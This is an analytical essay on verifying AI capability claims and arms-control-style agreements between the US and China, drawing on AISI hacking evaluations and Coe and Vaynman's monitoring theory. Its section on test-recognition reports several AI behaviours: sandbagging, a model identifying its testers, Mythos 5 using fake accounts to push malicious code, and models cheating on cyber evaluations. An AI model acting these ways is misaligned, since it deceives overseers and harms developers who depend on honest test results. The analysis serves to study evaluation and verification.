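A state can test a foreign model without permission if the developer has released its parameters. In 2026 AISI evaluated two openly released Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their hacking skills matched those of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which trailed the best American closed models.

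A tester that has a model's parameters knows which model it is evaluating and can repeat the test as often as it likes. China cannot do this with the strongest American models, because their developers keep the parameters secret. It can use the public versions, but safeguards may prevent these from helping with an attack. When each state tests on its own, Washington therefore learns more about Chinese models than Beijing learns about American ones, and neither learns anything about models the other has not released.

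Allies have gone further. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In July 2025 AISI reported on an international exercise in testing AI agents, which covered fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. These exercises can help governments agree on methods, but the participants had little reason to suspect one another of cheating.

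### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into a test network, the test proves that it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may still be capable, because the testers may have chosen poor instructions, given it too little time or been unlucky. A state that claims to comply with a ban on a capability has to rely on such failures, which are weaker evidence, to show that its model lacks that capability.

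Suppose a model fails in all of 100 independent runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the success rate that would make 100 failures only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a model fails all 100 runs of a test, observers can conclude that its success rate is below about 3 per cent, which may not be low enough. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts has a 61 per cent chance of failing all 100 runs, but an attacker who ran it 1,000 times would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts on a real network might alert its defenders, so the attacker's odds would probably be worse.

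The 3 per cent figure also applies only to the setup the testers used, including the model version, instructions, tools and computing limit. Another 10,000 failures with the same setup would not show what the model could do with better tools. AISI has found that raising the computing limit changes AI agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve.

The result of an evaluation with only a few runs depends heavily on luck. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company network. According to AISI, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no successes.

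### Models that recognise a test or underperform

A model can also fail a test that it is able to pass, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer may have trained it to underperform, or it may underperform without anyone intending it. In December 2025 AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced model.

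Models can sometimes work out who is testing them. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent called OpenClaw, running inside an isolated test environment, had identified the institute by name. It had also inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. AISI had taken some precautions against this.

A model's ability to recognise a test probably matters most when the test measures how the model tends to behave. A model cannot fake a skill it lacks, but it can behave well while it detects an observer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) described a dispute over this after AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether training had improved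 them or they had recognised the test. If a developer and a government institute with unusually good access cannot settle this, a rival state with only the published result is unlikely to.

Successes need checking too. In July 2026 AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats reaches the goal by a route the test was supposed to rule out, so its score may overstate the skill being tested. Evaluators can catch some cheating by reading the record of what the model did, so a foreign government would need access to those records as well as the scores.

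### How quickly a negative result can expire

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Each model began on a computer connected to the network, without a login, and nobody had planted a weakness for it to find. It had to obtain the stored, scrambled password of an administrator in the research department.

The table uses figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The last column assumes that the runs were independent.

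| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost | Success rate, with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | At least 78 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 | At least 76 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | Depends on the number of attempts |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network took five months to build, and AISI wrote on its blog that a model solved it "the first time we used it" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*).

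OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. If AISI had tested it then and certified that OpenAI's best public model could not break into this network, the certificate would have been correct, but by mid-November it would not have indicated what OpenAI's best model could do.

A negative result can become outdated even if the model keeps its name. In April, Mythos Preview had not completed the second of AISI's two simulated networks. By May, AISI had received a newer version of the same model, which completed both. An agreement that identified models by name would not have distinguished between the two versions.

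Different tests can also give different impressions of the same model's abilities. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated "Hard" but none rated "Elite". This does not contradict AISI's result, since the targets were different, but a government that had seen only the "Elite" score might have been too reassured.

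The Zero Energy result also has important limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network had automated protection but no human defenders, one of the standard Windows protections for passwords was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and used no cloud services.

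AISI had also set up a router incorrectly, which let the models reach internal servers without breaking into the outer ones. The test therefore shows what the models could do from a foothold inside the network, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they could have gained that foothold. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today" (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). The error matters less for comparing the models, provided GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same position.

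OpenAI's safety rules deal sensibly with negative evidence. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, so it strengthened its precautions. A treaty could likewise treat a model as capable until testers had good evidence that it was not. States would then have to agree on how much evidence was enough.

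### American government tests and outside auditors

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary system of government testing. According to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), the resulting framework lets companies submit advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House reviewed the framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early August. The threshold that determines which models it covers is classified.

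Thirty days is long enough to run an existing test. AISI's sessions with GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, but Zero Energy had taken five months to build. If a new model does something that no existing test measures, officials will probably not have time to design a good one before the release date.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team check this monitoring, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members is to receive their reports.

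On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

The auditors assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", in the accord's words (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). An auditor could find that a company had followed its testing procedure even if the procedure missed a dangerous capability. The accord also sets no common testing method and does not provide for a government-appointed auditor (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so two companies could both pass their audits after quite different checks.

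### What might a rival accept?

These arrangements could still reassure Americans. The US government can question a company's staff, compare its claims with those of other companies and prosecute anyone who lies to investigators. Beijing cannot do any of this. It also has to consider that Washington might help an American company hide a capability the government could want to use. An auditor chosen by the company and reporting to its board does little to remove that suspicion.

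China would have more reason to believe AISI's December result than an announcement that an American model was harmless. Britain is a close American ally, but it has no obvious motive to invent a success that alarms its own companies. Had AISI announced that the model was harmless, Chinese officials could reasonably have asked to see the test. But they cannot easily repeat the December test, because AISI had a version of the model without its safeguards.

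In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects access and verification to be among the difficult subjects. On 24 November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposed turning broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check. A joint team could confirm that "the model with this hash failed all 100 runs of this task, with these tools and this computing limit". That gives much less assurance than "our model is safe", but the latter is too vague to check.

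An agreement could also rely on successful tests, as the missile type rules did. Once a model had shown a banned capability in a verified test, the restrictions would apply to every later version of it, whatever those versions scored. States would not have to prove that those models lacked the capability. But a developer could avoid the restrictions by never submitting a model for an official test, so the agreement would have to require official tests, and inspectors would still need a way to find models that nobody had submitted.

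## How much certainty does an agreement need, and what does it cost the inspected side?

Official tests of AI models would bring foreign testers close to a rival's most valuable technology, and the testers might learn much more than whether the rival was complying. A government can therefore have good reason to refuse inspections even if it has broken no rule. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem accounts for a substantial share of past failures to control arms.

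In 2016 states spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces, about 2.2 per cent of world output. Two rivals could both cut their forces, keep the same balance of power and save money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. But a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked, and Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely allow this.

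### Why no level of access may suit both sides

In the model, one state can arm in secret and the other can monitor it. The first agrees not to arm, and in exchange the second gives it better terms in their disputes. If the second state catches the first cheating, it withdraws those terms, and the two go back to an arms race or a war.

The deal has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must detect cheating often enough to make it unattractive, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much to the second state that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

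Made-up numbers show how the two can collide. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 unit a year and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each year, and success would be worth 100 units. Keeping the deal is worth 20 units, which the cheater loses if monitors catch it or if it succeeds and the weapon becomes known. Leaving out the discount for future years:

expected loss from cheating = (0.1 + 0.9 × chance of detection) × 20

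expected gain from cheating = 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9

The expected loss from cheating outweighs the gain once the yearly chance of detection passes 39 per cent. If successful cheating were worth 150 units, the threshold would be 67 per cent. Suppose any inspections good enough to catch more than half of all violations would also show the rival which bases to bomb, so that the inspected side could accept at most a 50 per cent chance of detection. A deal with the 39 per cent threshold could still work, with detection between 39 and 50 per cent, but a deal with the 67 per cent threshold could not, because it would need more detection than the inspected side could safely allow.

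Without the security problem, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting the forbidden weapon. With complete access, the monitoring state would learn of cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by agreeing to one.

How badly the two requirements conflict depends on how small the weapon is, how quickly a state can make it, and roughly the properties that Vaynman and Volpe later called distinguishability and integration. Inspecting a few large plants that make fissile material reveals less about a country's defences than searching its military bases for bomb assembly. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases.

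### What happened in Iraq, between the wars and in the INF talks

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. It was most protective of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security. Inspectors had a good reason to visit both, since the palaces were big enough to hide weapons work and the security office had been in charge of concealing it. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

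Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Countries could count each other's battleships without inspectors because the ships took years to build, usually in the open. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw how little Britain had.

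In the talks on the INF Treaty, the United States at first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. American officials later concluded that they could not accept this, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. The final arrangement covered one Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, with a sensor meant to identify banned missiles without revealing the design of legal ones. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, deciding that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect anything of military value.

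The Iraqi case shows most clearly that a state with no banned weapons can still fear inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off the two sides would have avoided war, which is harder to accept. The United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might have continued even if he had proved he had no banned weapons.

Other researchers have put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal only because the monitoring that would satisfy them is too dangerous for the other side. The INF case only partly supports this. Soviet factories were no less secret in 1987 than in 1983, but new leaders in Moscow judged the danger differently, so politics influenced how severe the trade-off seemed. Vaynman has since argued in a book that uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible, according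 to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

Coe and Vaynman also credit better satellites for the success of the strategic arms talks that ended in 1972, after the missile freeze talks of 1964 had failed. In a later paper, Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to missiles and space rockets having become easier to tell apart. Either explanation fits the theory, since in both cases states could do without inspectors. If satellites made the difference, better sensors might also help with AI, but if it was the clearer distinction between missiles and rockets, sensors may help little as long as military and civilian AI work run on the same chips.

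### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

The Carter administration defended SALT II as "adequately" verifiable. Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper prepared at Ohio State University for a mock Senate hearing, explains that this means the chance of discovering a significant violation in time has to be high enough to deter it. Monitors do not need to catch every small breach, because verification is meant to protect a country's security, not to win legal arguments.

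The paper argues that SALT II easily met this standard. A new missile has to pass through development, testing, production and deployment, and American monitors could observe something at each stage. Even if they had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing the activity at each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. This assumes that the four chances are independent, but a state that is good at hiding its factories may be good at hiding its test sites too, so the real chance of missing everything could be much higher. The method also suits a ten-year missile programme better than an AI training run of a few months.

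The Reagan administration wanted a stricter standard, which it called "effective" verification. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, told the Senate that verification of the INF Treaty would be effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit.

The two standards are closer than the politics suggested. Both allow monitors to miss minor violations, and both require timely warning. "Adequate" emphasizes deterring the cheater more, while Nitze's test puts more weight on being able to respond. Either way, officials must decide which violations matter and how long a response would take. Ten hidden warheads would hardly matter to a country with thousands, but they could matter a great deal if everyone else had given theirs up.

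Instruments cannot settle those decisions. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain why. In the dispute over muffled nuclear explosions, opponents of a complete test ban assumed the conditions that most favoured a cheater and treated any remaining risk as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to muffle a test and what would happen to a state that was caught. The science limited what each side could plausibly claim, but it did not determine how much risk governments should accept. The same was true of the 1963 dispute over how many inspections to allow.

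Secrecy made the argument harder to settle in public. The United States did not officially admit until 1978 that it photographed the Soviet Union from space. SIPRI suggests that President Carter might have released satellite pictures to win support for SALT II if the intelligence agencies had not resisted.

AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight and calls this a fragile political choice. That seems right for the Biological Weapons Convention but less fair to the naval treaties between the wars, whose parties did without formal verification because spies and newspapers were good enough for monitoring.

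### What does an alarm prove?

Coe and Vaynman's main model leaves out false alarms. They note that a modest number would not change their results much, but that more would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied.

Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance of cheating in any given year. The monitoring system detects cheating in 90 per cent of the years when it occurs, but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years. Over 1,000 such years, the state would on average cheat in 50, and the system would detect 45 of those. It would also raise 47.5 false alarms in the 950 honest years.

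chance of cheating after an alarm = 45 ÷ (45 + 47.5) ≈ 49 per cent

An alarm from a system that seems 90 per cent reliable is therefore about as likely to be false as true. A government would be equally reckless to ignore the alarm or to abandon a treaty because of it.

A second, independent check would help a great deal. In the table, an inspection after the alarm is assumed to have the same error rates as the first check, and the monitoring government's initial level of suspicion varies.

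| Chance of cheating before the alarm | After the alarm | If the inspection also finds a violation | If the inspection finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 15 per cent | 77 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 49 per cent | 94 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 82 per cent | 99 per cent | 32 per cent |

Two officials can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same alarm. One who already trusted the other state would still think it was probably honest, while one who distrusted it would be fairly sure it had cheated. If an inspection confirms the violation, both will think cheating likely. If it finds nothing, the distrustful official will still see a one in three chance of cheating, which may be too high to accept.

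The suspected state might also refuse the inspection. How much a refusal proves depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose that every cheater refuses, and that half of honest states do too because they have other secrets to protect. In the 5 per cent example, a refusal would raise the chance of cheating from 49 to 65 per cent. If every honest state refused too, the chance would stay at 49 per cent. American officials before the Iraq war treated refusal as much stronger evidence than in these examples, partly because few of them understood how much Saddam feared the inspectors for reasons other than hiding weapons.

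Inspectors are not always necessary at this stage. The Mershon Center paper counts a state's answers to questions as part of verification. If the state explains a suspicious event openly, the other side can be more confident that nothing is wrong. If it doesn't, the other side can ask for consultations, demand a correction or threaten to relax its own compliance in the same area.

### Daley's agreement to declare large training runs

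Daley applies these lessons to an imaginary agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covered, and could carry out the run only with monitors watching. The purpose would be to give each government some warning of what the other was about to do, without limiting what either side built.

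National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical office run jointly by the two governments would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for controlled access if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious violation and what the consequences would be.

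A company using every chip at a site as large as Colossus 1 could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 days. An office that received records once a month might discover an undeclared run only after someone had copied the finished model. Monthly records would then fail Nitze's test, however accurate they were. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a quick procedure for challenges.

The records could also reveal a lot besides compliance. A rival might learn how quickly a country can bring its chips together for one project, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres do secret government work. Even brief reports could show how often a company starts new experiments, especially if an intelligence agency combined the reports with satellite pictures, electricity data and job advertisements. Better AI would make such inferences easier, so a rival could store today's reports and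 learn more from them in five years.

Missile telemetry caused a similar dispute, even though no inspectors were involved. SIPRI points out that the data needed to check a missile's throw-weight also help to estimate its accuracy, which SALT II did not limit. Soviet negotiators wanted monitoring to collect only what the treaty required. The Soviet Union began encrypting telemetry in the mid-1970s, after its spies learned how much American satellites could pick up.

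Daley thinks such fears could reinforce themselves. Suppose China worries about espionage and agrees to supply only monthly totals. American analysts then cannot rule out a hidden run, and opponents in Congress say the agreement is unverifiable unless China hands over hourly records. That demand makes Chinese officials more worried about espionage, so they offer even less. Better technology may not help, because a system that detects more cheating can also reveal more secrets.

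This prediction is plausible, but in the INF talks, American demands for access shrank once officials considered what Soviet inspectors would see in return. An AI agreement would also apply to both sides, and American companies would probably dislike Chinese inspections enough to discourage the most extreme demands in Washington.

To slow the cycle, Daley proposes "filterability," which means the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected country should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test how much information leaks when someone queries the system many times or combines its answers with other data. The sensor at Votkinsk worked in a similar way for missiles.

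Lawfare argues that software that both sides have inspected, as in confidential computing, has an advantage over human inspectors, because nobody can make a person forget what else they saw. This is a good answer to part of Coe and Vaynman's problem, but it does not stop an intelligence agency from drawing conclusions from the approved answers, and Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. Researchers have measured and reduced this leakage in six small verification tasks, but these fall far short of a whole agreement that a hostile state is trying to exploit.

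He also suggests that a panel both sides trust should test claims about how somemight cheat, using assumptions agreed in advance. This would make it harder for opponents to raise a new technical objection each time the two governments came close to a deal. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. AI is changing too fast to allow that much time, so Daley wants short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

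### Would a decisive lead change the incentives?

Daley's agreement makes sense only if both countries care more about getting warning than about being able to surprise each other. He thinks this is most likely when neither expects a small lead to last. Each side can then keep developing AI without having to assume the worst about what the other is hiding.

A leader that expected to stay ahead permanently would have little reason to take part, since its rival would learn from a declared run when to speed up. The trailing country would welcome the warning but would also have more to gain from a secret project. In the earlier example, increasing the value of successful cheating by half raised the necessary chance of detection from 39 to 67 per cent.

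Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. So neither side has much reason to settle for its current position. But nobody knows whether a lead of several months would be decisive, and that uncertainty gives even the leader some reason to want warning. Both countries could also suffer if an AI system built by either one got out of control, and this is the danger their governments have so far found it easiest to agree on.

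### The US-China dialogue

When Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The American account also included a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. In the more general Chinese account, they could continue to exchange views and jointly prevent misuse.

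Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

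Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke more broadly, calling for more communication about AI's safety risks and saying AI must always remain under human control. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month. The known results are a shared principle, which only the American side has described in military terms, and an incident channel whose working rules are not public.

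None of this is arms control, since the dialogue does not restrict what either country may build and has no provision for verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks (2026) explains in an article on the September agreement. The article compares the dialogue to confidence-building measures such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and the 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea, which were meant to keep rivals from starting a war that neither wanted. The hotline did not limit missiles, but American presidents used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation.

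An AI incident channel could be useful in a similar way. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first need its own companies to report such incidents, and the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. The channel would still depend on voluntary disclosure, so a government could hide a training run by not mentioning it.

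### Joint proposals and sceptics

Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve that includes American and Chinese researchers, go further towards verification in their November paper. They divide possible methods into three kinds, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They want the two countries to develop verification tools in a way that both can trust. They acknowledge that some methods are much less mature than others and that officials and companies would have to help decide which are acceptable.

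In the newsletter essay *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and James McKeon make a related proposal for an exchange between verification experts. Both come from nuclear policy, where they think politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology. They still recommend doing the technical work now, so that it is ready if the politics improve. They also warn against designing verification around the worst imaginable case, because that would make almost any agreement look inadequate.

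Some American sceptics think an agreement would simply help China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. They add that China is behind and so would benefit from slowing everyone else down. If they are right about Beijing's intentions, that is a strong argument against an agreement based on trust, but a much weaker one against Daley's, which would let both sides keep building and would check their declarations. Their point about courts is stronger, because a government that controls its companies and press can hide a violation more easily.

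A July 2026 paper from their publisher, NIPP (2026), objects to the whole approach of counting and capping AI like a class of weapons. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology whose strategic importance lies in industrial competition over chips, factories and talent. This is a fair warning about limits on AI in general, but it applies less to a rule about very large training runs, because monitors would check that rule by counting some of the same industrial inputs.

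Chinese objections in November were mostly about American chip policy. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the US rules of 16 November on remote access to advanced chips. He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm. He was talking about trade, not verification, but the dispute would make Daley's agreement harder to accept. China would have to give a joint office an inventory of its AI chips, and the United States would learn from it where its export controls had failed.
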